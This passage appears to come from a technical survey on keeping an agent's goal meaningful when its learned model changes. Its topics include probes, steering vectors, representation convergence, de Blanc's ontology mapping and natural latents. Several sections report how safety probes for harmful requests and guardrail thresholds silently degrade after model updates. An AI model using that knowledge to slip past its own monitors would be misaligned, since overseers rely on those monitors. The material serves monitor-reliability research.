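| Looks up the same place, now at 0.1, and uses straight-line distance | about 3.3 metres |
| Looks up the same place and measures along the decoded corridor | 2 metres |

Only the last version keeps the goal the same. It requires a stored observation of the place, so that the new model can locate it, and a fixed way to measure distances between observations, neither of which is a latent coordinate.

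Then the robot discovers a door half a metre from that place, with the far end of the corridor just behind it. The new model's surface includes the doorway, so the far end is now within distance 1 and the goal allows the robot to go there. Whether it should depends on why the designer wanted the robot nearby. The shortcut helps if the purpose was to reach the charger quickly, but the goal now fails if the purpose was to keep the robot away from a staircase at the far end.

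### Two learned thermometers

A goal can also refer to a quantity that a learned model estimates, such as temperature. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, asks when such an estimate counts as a measurement. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be any two models that the same training procedure could equally well have produced, and let $\phi_1(o)$ and $\phi_2(o)$ be their internal representations of an observation $o$. The measurement is stable if

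$$m_1(\phi_1(o), c) \approx m_2(\phi_2(o), c)$$

for every observation and every context $c$ in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The sign $\approx$ allows for the admissible transformations of the quantity's scale. The internal representations may differ as much as they like.

In Žliobaitė's case study, two linear models estimate temperature from air-quality data. Both use two measures of humidity, and each adds two chemical sensors that the other doesn't use. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of the record and tested them on the last 20%. The plots show similar accuracy, with root-mean-square errors of at most about 1.4 degrees. Yet the difference between the two estimates ranged from about −0.3 to +0.4 degrees and varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the procedure does not yield a well-defined measurement, because the value depends on which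 model one uses.

That verdict seems strict, since the models differ by less than half a degree, which appears to be smaller than their own errors. An agent that had to hold a room at 20 degrees would do nearly the same with either model. Both models learned from readings in degrees Celsius, so their unit is fixed, although the definition, read literally, would allow a difference that grows linearly with temperature, because two interval scales can differ in that way. The check is more useful for quantities such as harm or user satisfaction, which we have no instrument to measure. If two equally accurate models disagree about those, there may be no independent reading to show which is right.

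### Probes after an update

Developers often fit a probe on one version of a language model and want to keep using it on the next. They usually score probes by AUC, the chance that a random example with the property being probed for gets a higher reading than a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two language models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and applied the probes unchanged, which gave 2,520 test cases. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits and is meant to preserve its outputs, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases,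 while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

The information was mostly still there. In the median case, a probe refitted on the updated model recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, the original probe met a lenient standard in all 111 cases that needed repair, either recovering half of the lost AUC or getting above 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had lost the most, recovered between 92% and 102% of their loss.

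The map has to be more general than a rotation in at least some cases. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rotation undid about half of the drift, while an affine map fully restored the probes in all nine cases.

The results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) look more reassuring. Tsatsos applied probes for unsafe requests from four base models to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe measures only one direction, so it cannot detect movement at right angles to it. The angles also depend on a choice of scale, as angles between activations usually do.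 Tsatsos first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without that step, the cosine for one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts sampled.

These probes survived when so many of Duan's did not, probably more because of the property being detected than the amount of training. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. Duan used the same set for one of the four probes, and that probe was by far the most stable, with large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the personal information probe. Some of Duan's fine-tuning also directly retrained how the models handle personal information.

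### Order survives better than thresholds

AUC depends only on the order of the readings, so it stays the same under any increasing transformation of them. But a probe that raises an alarm also needs a threshold, which is a particular value of the reading. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed in 18 tests covering 16 updates of public models. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058. But the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in another, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first phase.

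The instruction "choose the plan with the higher reading" is therefore more likely to keep its meaning after an update than "keep the reading above 10". A designer can make the second robust by stating the threshold as a rank among stored examples, as the reset does. The AUC figures are weaker evidence for the first than they appear, because they average over ordinary prompts. An agent that searches for the highest reading will favour unusual options, and two probes can agree on nearly all ordinary cases but disagree on unusual ones.

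### Moving a goal to a different model

Models from different families learn their coordinates separately, and their activations often have different lengths, so moving a probe between them requires a map. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through pairs of models and found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations. They used it to move probes across all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. Probes for properties of the input, such as whether a request is harmful or a maths problem is hard, kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes fitted directly on the new model. Probes for whether a statement is true kept 86%.

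Properties of the model's own behaviour transferred less well. One probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Its AUC fell from 0.78 on the original model to 0.71 on others, and a more finely tuned version's fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the first drop to the fact that different models give in on different prompts. Even a perfect map could not remove this part, because the property being predicted changes with the model.

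A closer fit between two models doesn't guarantee a better transfer. More flexible maps, including small neural networks, matched the activations for general sentences better than a rotation did, but transferred the probes less well. These maps shrink some directions more than others, which can distort the direction the probe uses. A designer who moves a goal between models therefore has to test that goal directly instead of relying on how well the models align overall.

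The evidence for steering vectors is more mixed. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors that improve mathematical reasoning kept a non-trivial part of their gain in most swaps between the base, chat and mathematics versions of the same model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports successful transfers between models of different sizes within a family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that make a model answer in a given language transferred well for only some languages, and vectors for following format instructions transferred less well. Alpman and Altun limited their study to reading activations because their preliminary attempts to write rotated states back into a model had failed.

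A steering vector can also lose its effect even when its values barely change. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering directly into models' weights and then fine-tuned the models. The edit remained almost unchanged, but some of the fine-tuned models lost much of the behaviour it was meant to produce. Checking that a stored goal is intact therefore doesn't show that it still has the intended effect.

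### Subgoals that drift during training

Designers of hierarchical agents have dealt with a practical version of this problem for years. In these agents, an upper level sets a subgoal every few steps as a latent vector, and a lower level gets more reward the closer it brings the current state's latent vector to that subgoal. The encoder that computes these vectors is still learning while both levels train.

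Suppose the encoder assigns 3 to the kitchen and 5 to the hall, and the upper level has learned to send the robot to the hall by setting 5 as the subgoal. After an update, the encoder assigns 5 to the kitchen and 7 to the hall, although the house hasn't changed. The number 5 is still a valid subgoal, but the lower level now gets its full reward for reaching the kitchen. The upper level's experience is misleading too, because setting 5 no longer sends the robot to the hall.

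*Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021) proposes penalising the encoder for moving a state away from its previous latent vector. The penalty is larger for states that the encoder already represents well, so the encoder can still revise the others. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023) uses a similar penalty. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the single encoder with a probability distribution over possible encoders, partly because a single encoder may fit poorly in regions the agent has hardly visited.

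The penalty preserves old subgoals by limiting how far the encoder can change, so there is a trade-off between keeping goals stable and learning a better representation. The agent could instead store an observation of the hall and encode it again after every update, which would satisfy Xi and Bloem-Reddy's condition on selection. This is difficult for these agents because the upper level outputs vectors directly, and a vector may not match any observation the agent has made.

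### Do capable networks converge?

All of this would be easier if good networks ended up with much the same representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. This is supposed to happen even if the networks have different architectures, or if one learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks converge to.

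The main criticism concerns how researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) compared similarity scores with the chance scores they got by shuffling the data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models and comparisons that search over many layers get higher scores partly by chance. After correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours still grew with model size, but the distances between those neighbours did not align.

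If that is right, "treat this situation like the stored example it most resembles" is more likely to keep its meaning when the model changes than "stay within distance 1 of this example". However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of the criticism. It shows that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best score over many layers, and so treats overall convergence as an open question.

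Similarity between networks may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using CKA, a standard similarity score with a maximum of 1. Models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so training made the models less alike. The similarity that remained may come from their shared architecture and data rather than from a common model of reality. The trained models were most alike in how they process inputs and less alike in the later stages that produce a decision. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that a high similarity score could reflect a spurious correlation instead of shared content.

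These comparisons mostly involve models of images and text, whereas an agent's goal depends on a model of what its actions will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored. The evidence so far gives a designer reason to expect a new model to distinguish many of the same things as the old one, but little reason to expect the distances between them to be the same.

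## Can a goal be carried over by matching the structure of two models?

Duan fitted maps between two versions of a network that had processed the same prompts, so it was clear which activations corresponded. In 2011, de Blanc proposed a method that needs no shared examples. It compares how the states of two models respond to the agent's actions and what the agent observes in them, then matches the states that behave most alike.

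### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc considers models with a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent sends one of a fixed set of action symbols, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces one of a fixed set of sensor symbols. For each action $x$, a transition matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the new state given the previous one. A single sensor matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of the sensor symbols given the new state. Each matrix has one column for each state. The action and sensor symbols belong to the agent's body, so they are the same in the old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1), but the states can differ in number and meaning.

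The old goal is a utility function $U$ on the old states. To apply it to the new ones, de Blanc looks for a translation map $\phi$ that turns each new state $j$ into a set of probabilities $\phi_{ij}$ over the old states $i$. The new utility function is the old one composed with this map:

$$U'(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

The map should meet three requirements:

- The structure of the two models determines it, and the labels of the states are irrelevant.
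- If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from their labels, the map is an isomorphism, which pairs every state with its exact counterpart.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, the map is nearly an isomorphism.

To measure how close a map comes to this, de Blanc adds a map $\psi$ in the other direction and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Suppose we want to predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model but have only the old one. We can translate the current state into the old model with $\phi$, apply the action there, and translate the result back with $\psi$. In matrix form this is $\psi T_0^x \phi$, which should be close to $T_1^x$. Sensor symbols need no translation back, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same should hold with the two models exchanged. The best pair of maps minimises

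$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p \log (p/q)$ for a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, added up over the columns. It is zero for a perfect match and grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero for something that can happen. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

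### The corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end, and neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has utility 1 and the others 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places.

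In the old model's matrices, "right" leads from place 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 to itself, and "left" does the reverse. The new model has one more step in each direction, and the sensor reads "neither" at three places instead of two.

De Blanc used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The table shows the best map from ten runs, the resulting utilities for the original goal, and what the same map would do to two other goals.

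| New place | Translation into the old model | "Stand at the right end" | "Stand in place 3" | "Go right", with old utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | place 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | place 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | place 2 (0.503) or place 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 0.5 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | place 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | place 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The original goal carries over as most people would want. The middle place splits almost evenly because the two corridors look the same from either end.

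How the other goals carry over depends heavily on the map. Old place 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and the map matches old place 3 to the one near the right end. If the designer had been counting from a door on the left, the agent would now stand in the wrong place. With the graded goal, every step to the right used to be worth 1, but the two steps through the middle are now worth only half as much each. The agent would therefore prefer staying in place 2 to an even gamble between places 1 and 3, whereas equal steps would make it indifferent.

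De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the old places but not of the new middle one. The old places come back with probability at least 0.85, and the new one with probability 0.28. The simulation is also poor there. A step right from place 2 always leads to place 3, but the simulated step leads to place 4 with probability 0.72. The map carries the original goal over correctly because that goal depends only on an end of the corridor, where the match is good.

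### A ring of identical rooms

Suppose a permutation $\sigma$ of the old states is an automorphism, meaning that it leaves every transition and sensor probability the same. Relabelling the states by $\sigma$ then gives back the same model. A map that depends only on structure, and not on labels, must therefore stay the same too, so $\phi_{\sigma(i)j} = \phi_{ij}$. This means the map must give equal probability to any two old states that a symmetry exchanges. If the old goal preferred one of them, averaging removes that preference.

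The corridor has no such symmetry, because reversing it would swap the symbols "left" and "right", which the method keeps fixed. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors are replaced. If the method also had to match the symbols, the reversed map would score as well as the original, and the goal could just as easily become "stand at the left end".

Now consider four identical rooms in a ring, with one action, "step clockwise", and the same sensor reading everywhere. Every rotation of the ring is an automorphism, and some rotation carries any room to any other. A meaningful utility function must therefore give all four rooms the same value. (Adding a "stay" action, so that the agent has a choice, changes none of this.)

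Suppose the agent's goal is "be in room 1" and its new model is the same ring with new labels. Four maps match the two models perfectly. Hill climbing can end at any of them, depending on its random start, so the agent may end up with any one of the four rooms as its goal. Averaging the four maps would remove the dependence on chance, but it would give every room a utility of 1/4. The averaged map also isn't an isomorphism, and it scores 16 bits, while each of the four maps scores 0, the best possible score. De Blanc's requirements therefore conflict in a symmetric model, because the structure cannot determine which of several isomorphisms to use.

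Adding something to the rooms removes some or all of the symmetry:

| What the rooms contain | Rotations that preserve the model | Meaningful utility functions |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four, counting "no turn" | constants only |
| a lamp in every second room | no turn and the half-turn | any that depend only on whether the room is lit |
| a bell in one room | no turn | all |

With the lamps, two maps are perfect. Both match lit rooms with lit rooms, so the goal "be in a lit room" carries over whichever map the search finds. With the bell, only one map is perfect, because every room has its own description, such as "two steps past the bell".

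A small difference between rooms is less useful in practice. Suppose the agent hears a bell 60% of the time in one room and 50% of the time in the others. Only one map is perfect, but the three wrong rotations score just 0.12 bits worse. Any small change to a wrong rotation worsens the transition match more than it improves the sensor match, so a search that reaches one of them will stay there.

Some goals remain meaningful even in the plain ring. One is "finish in the room opposite the one you started in", because a rotation moves both rooms together. But De Blanc's utility functions can't express this goal unless the states also record where the agent started.

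### Merging states that behave alike

De Blanc took the idea of mutual simulation from computer science, where it is called bisimulation. Researchers in reinforcement learning use bisimulation within a single model to decide which states they can safely merge. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and if, for every action, they have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

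A homomorphism of Markov decision processes, which are models with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, is a more general notion. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits it to Ravindran and Barto in 2001. It maps a decision problem onto a smaller one and preserves the value of every policy carried over from the smaller problem, not only the best one. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), the main difference is that bisimulation compares the effects of actions with the same name, while a homomorphism can also rename the actions, differently in each state. In an example from *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023), a robot throwing a ball with its left hand when the ball starts there is equivalent to the mirrored throw with its right. Bisimulation misses such cases, and according to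 *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), it cannot simplify even a two-by-two grid.

When two states are merged exactly when a symmetry maps one to the other, each set of merged states is called an orbit, and *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the smaller model as the quotient. The quotient of the plain ring has one room, and the quotient of the ring with lamps has a lit room and a dark room that alternate. A utility function is meaningful exactly when it can be defined on the quotient.

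These methods include the rewards in the structure they preserve, whereas de Blanc matches the models before carrying over the goal. Including the goal would break the old ring's symmetry, since "be in room 1" singles out one room. But this wouldn't help translate the goal, because the new ring has no rewards to match it with.

If we leave rewards out and compare only observations, bisimulation is a stricter test than automorphism. Suppose the agent's model also contains a separate ring of three rooms, and all seven rooms look the same. No automorphism carries a room from one ring to the other, so "be in the ring of three" passes the automorphism test. But all seven rooms are bisimilar, so the agent could never tell from its observations which ring it is in, and a simpler model that merged all the rooms would make the same predictions. A goal can therefore pass the automorphism test while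 depending on a distinction that doesn't affect any prediction.

De Blanc's criterion doesn't treat two models as equivalent just because they predict the same observations, since it also compares their hidden states. The plain ring of four rooms predicts exactly the same observations as a model with a single room whose exit leads back into it, but no pair of maps between the two models scores better than 8 bits.

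Exact bisimulation is rare in realistic models. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes how later researchers replaced it with a distance between states. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that a weaker condition allows abstractions that are neither bisimulations nor homomorphisms. Symmetries are also hard to find. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) cites a 2008 result that finding them automatically in a discrete problem is as hard as checking whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels.

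### Objections to the method

Critics have questioned whether the agent needs to search for a map, because the evidence that leads it to a new model often suggests how the old states correspond to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, changed the range of possible velocities but came with rules for combining them. This argument seems right for theories that people construct and for agents that knowingly split one state into several. It is less convincing for a retrained network, which comes with no such clues.

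Another objection is that composing the old utility with a map can give a crude goal. Suppose an agent wants to get as far right as possible along a line of ten places, and its new model divides each place into ten. If the map sends each block of ten to one old place, the agent gains nothing by moving from the 91st place to the 100th. De Blanc's map is probabilistic, so it can make the utility rise more gradually, as it did in the corridor, but the criterion doesn't require this.

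The choice of score is also somewhat arbitrary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and de Blanc gives no argument for preferring it to other measures. The score counts every state equally, so in a large model, a map could match thousands of irrelevant states well and still mismatch the few that matter to the goal. That error would be hard to notice because the resulting goal would mostly resemble the old one.

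De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. Matching two 1,000-state models already requires two maps with a million probabilities each. He leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths for others to solve.

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes matching only a description of what the goal mentions, which is a smaller task than matching whole models. For a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent only has to recognise John Smith and his health. But in the ring of identical rooms, any description of one room by its contents would match all four.

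### Embedding spaces without shared examples

Since 2025, researchers have matched far larger structures than de Blanc could. They match the similarities between embeddings (the arrays of numbers that networks assign to texts or images) instead of the effects of actions. The newer methods are useful when only stored embeddings remain from the old network, or when the two networks take different kinds of input. Anyone who can run both networks on the same inputs can create shared examples and doesn't need these methods.

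The method of Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, is the easiest to follow. It sorts each network's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every two clusters $i$ and $j$. It then looks for the pairing $\pi$ of clusters that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

Suppose network A has clusters for cooking, sport and law. The similarity is 0.5 between cooking and sport, 0.3 between sport and law, and 0.1 between cooking and law. Network B has clusters X, Y and Z, with similarities of 0.5 between Y and Z, 0.3 between X and Y, and 0.1 between X and Z. The only pairing that preserves the similarities is cooking with Z, sport with Y and law with X. If all three similarities were equal, every pairing would preserve them, as in the ring of identical rooms.

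Dar repeats the clustering 30 times, computes a rotation from the results, and refines it by matching translated embeddings to their nearest neighbours. Among five text models, the rotation matched 96% to 100% of sentences to the right counterpart out of 8,192 candidates, even though the two models being matched had processed entirely different sentences during fitting. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. For one pair of models, the method often reached a worse solution. This happened less often after Dar raised the number of clusters to 30, but it still happened sometimes.

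This work simplifies vec2vec, which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* as the first method to translate text embeddings without any shared examples. They train translators in both directions and, much like de Blanc, penalise them if translating an embedding there and back changes it. Other penalties train the translators to preserve the similarities between texts and to produce embeddings that resemble the target model's. For one pair of models, accuracy was 91% with all the penalties, but 0% when either the round-trip penalty or the similarity penalty was removed.

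The translators' accuracy on ordinary text was between 82% and 100%, but training them was unreliable. For two related models, 14 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with only 3 of 15 for two unrelated models. The translators were also much less accurate on medical records, which differed from their training texts. Accuracy there ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models.

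In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another by rotating one set of activations to fit the other. With the best of 50 random starts, the joined network recognised 96.6% of handwritten digits, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted to shared examples. On a harder task with 100 categories, it scored 31.2%, compared with 34.5% for the fitted rotation. They suggest that such methods work better when the activations have less symmetry, as one would expect from the ring of rooms.

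Matching images with text is harder. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of captions that a map ranks above an image's true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.154, which means that about 154 of 1,000 captions would rank above the right one, compared with fewer than one for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The maps mostly recovered the kind of scene and the broad type of object, so a goal such as "be in a kitchen" might carry over, but "keep the kettle off the stove" probably wouldn't. The maps worked better for networks with more similar geometry. However, the usual similarity scores require shared examples, so nobody can yet reliably predict from unpaired data whether a match will succeed.

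In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) improved these results by combining several networks. They ran seven image networks on one set of images and three text networks on a separate set of texts, pooled each group's embeddings, and matched the two pools. When they matched the networks one pair at a time, 68 of 105 attempts failed, meaning the error was above 0.05. With pooling, no attempts failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010.

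In 44 of 48 moderate matching failures, the pooled map scored better on the pairwise method's own objective than the map that method had found, so the search had missed a better solution. But in 15 of the 17 worst failures, the wrong map scored better. The same happened with radiology images and molecules, where pooling left errors of 0.51 and 0.52, although maps fitted to true pairs reached 0.15 and 0.06. More searching cannot fix this, because the best structural match is not the correct one. These cases are worse than the ring of rooms, where the correct map ties for the best score.

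A designer without shared examples therefore needs another way to recognise a bad match. Yin and colleagues check whether a map's pairings agree with those of maps between other networks. This check separated good maps from bad ones better than the objective did (an AUC of 0.97 against 0.87). However, a threshold chosen on one collection of images flagged 13 of 20 good maps as bad on another.

Even a few shared examples make a large difference. With up to 20 known pairs of images and captions, Schnaus and colleagues' method had an error at least 14 times lower than the best competing method, which relied more heavily on the pairs. In the ring of identical rooms, a single known pair is enough, because once we know that room 3 in the new model is room 1 in the old one, the clockwise steps determine the other three.

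## Which variables must reappear in any other good model?

We could search for a map between two models with more confidence if we knew in advance that the new model had to contain the variable the goal mentions. John Wentworth and David Lorell have found conditions that guarantee this for some variables. Wentworth had earlier described the underlying problem as one about what people want.

### Values defined on unobserved variables

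Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that people mostly care about things they infer, not things they sense. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, whether or not they ever find out. In decision-theoretic terms, the person's utility function depends on the actual values of latent variables, not on the person's estimates of them.

An AI that tries to help this person has its own model. It may predict poorly if it plans with the person's model, but its own model may lack the variables in the person's utility function. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in another model, or in the world, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means here.

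Using observations instead doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible futures. They will mark down a future in which mass graves appear on the news, but probably not one in which the killings stay out of sight. The AI could then conclude that people prefer hidden atrocities.

In a review posted with the essay, the reviewer notes that this problem is very similar to de Blanc's, except that the goal moves from a person to an AI. The reviewer suggests defining the reward on a loose, permanent ontology and considering only hypotheses that come with a map into it. The agent can then evaluate the goal under every hypothesis, but it can never adopt a model that doesn't fit the original ontology.

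### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, place weaker demands on the new model. They consider two models that give the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, typically from different places or times. They assume that each model's latent variable $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that once we know $\Lambda$, one part tells us nothing more about the other:

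$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

This condition is mediation. The other condition is redundancy. A variable $M$ is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it, which means that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$M = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier essay, describes two pictures that have one. Both contain the same random green lines, and each also has its own random purple lines.

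| Candidate variable | Makes the pictures independent? | Readable from either picture alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All the green lines | yes | yes |
| The whole first picture | yes | no, because the second lacks its purple lines |
| Whether there are more than ten green lines | no, because the pictures share other details | yes |
| The purple lines in the first picture | no | no |

Only the green lines pass both tests. They contain everything that the two pictures share and nothing else.

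### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and $M$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $M$. The proof is short when there are two parts and the variables are discrete. Let $\lambda$ be any value of $\Lambda$ and $m$ any value of $M$.

1. Given $\lambda$, the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
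2. Let $p$ be the probability, given $\lambda$, that $f_1(X_1) = m$. Since $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, $p$ is also the probability that $f_2(X_2) = m$, and the probability that both equal $m$.
3. Because the two are independent, the probability that both equal $m$ is $p \times p$.
4. So $p = p^2$, which means that $p$ is 0 or 1.

Given $\lambda$, every value of $M$ is therefore either certain or impossible, so exactly one is certain. The proof uses no property of $\Lambda$ except mediation. So if a new model's latent variable explains what the pictures share, it also determines the green lines, however the model encodes the pictures.

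The converse is almost as easy to prove. Suppose $M$ is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's latent variable, whatever that variable is. The new model could use $X_1$ as its latent variable, because once we know $X_1$, we can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. It could also use $X_2$. So $M$ must be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the old model's latent variable also mediates, so it can have this guarantee only if it is a natural latent.

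A goal can use a redundant variable even if that variable doesn't mediate. For example, "more than ten green lines" isn't a natural latent, but it is redundant, so any model that explains the pictures determines it. If a natural latent exists, it determines every redundant variable, because it is itself a mediator. It is therefore the most detailed variable a goal can mention that any such model is guaranteed to determine. At the other extreme, a constant is always redundant, but a goal that depends only on a constant doesn't rank any outcome above another.

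### Evaluating the goal in the new model

Suppose a household robot has two cameras. One sees the front door and the hall lamp, and the other sees the door and the porch lamp. The door and the two lamps vary independently, so the state of the door is a natural latent. The robot's new model has a single latent variable with values 0 to 3, and nobody knows what they mean. To evaluate the goal "keep the door closed" at 2, the robot can let the new model generate a hall-camera picture for that value and apply its old rule for recognising a closed door. In general,

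$$U'(\lambda) = U(f_1(x_1))$$

for any $x_1$ that is possible given $\lambda$. If 2 produces a picture of an open door with the lamp off, it gets utility 0. Another picture for the same value might show something different in other respects, but the theorem guarantees that it shows the door in the same state.

This requires the robot to keep the rule $f_1$ and the new model to be able to generate observations, which a model that predicts only its own latent states can't do. In a large network, someone also has to find which activations mediate. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to do the hard work of identifying which words refer to which natural latents.

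Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they are the same variable up to a renaming of its values. In Stevens's terms, this theorem alone gives only a nominal scale. It guarantees that the new model distinguishes an open door from a closed one or 20 degrees from 25, but not that it orders temperatures or spaces them evenly. If a goal depends on order or distance, that information has to come from the old rule.

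### Temperatures and coins

Exact natural latents are rare outside constructed examples. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, is approximate. They divide the gas into separate chunks, each with a great many molecules. We can estimate the temperature precisely from any one chunk, so temperature is almost redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one.

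This doesn't directly help de Blanc's agent, which wanted to hold a region at a particular temperature. The observables in the example are the states of molecules, and a new model without molecules assigns no probabilities to them. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that theories of this kind require the agents to agree already on some given variables, such as instrument readings. The agent would do better to define its goal by what thermometers at opposite ends of the region have in common. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about the thermometers and explains why they agree, it must determine that shared reading, at least approximately.

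How good is the approximation? *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a compact proof of the theorem that allows for errors. Write $H(M \mid \Lambda)$ for the uncertainty about $M$, in bits, that remains once we know $\Lambda$, and $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ for the information that the parts still share. Then

$$H(M \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(M \mid X_1) + H(M \mid X_2)$$

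Suppose we already know $\Lambda$ but are still uncertain about $M$. Redundancy limits how much of that uncertainty would remain after we observed $X_1$. Of the uncertainty that $X_1$ would resolve, mediation limits the part that $X_2$ would also resolve, and redundancy limits the rest.

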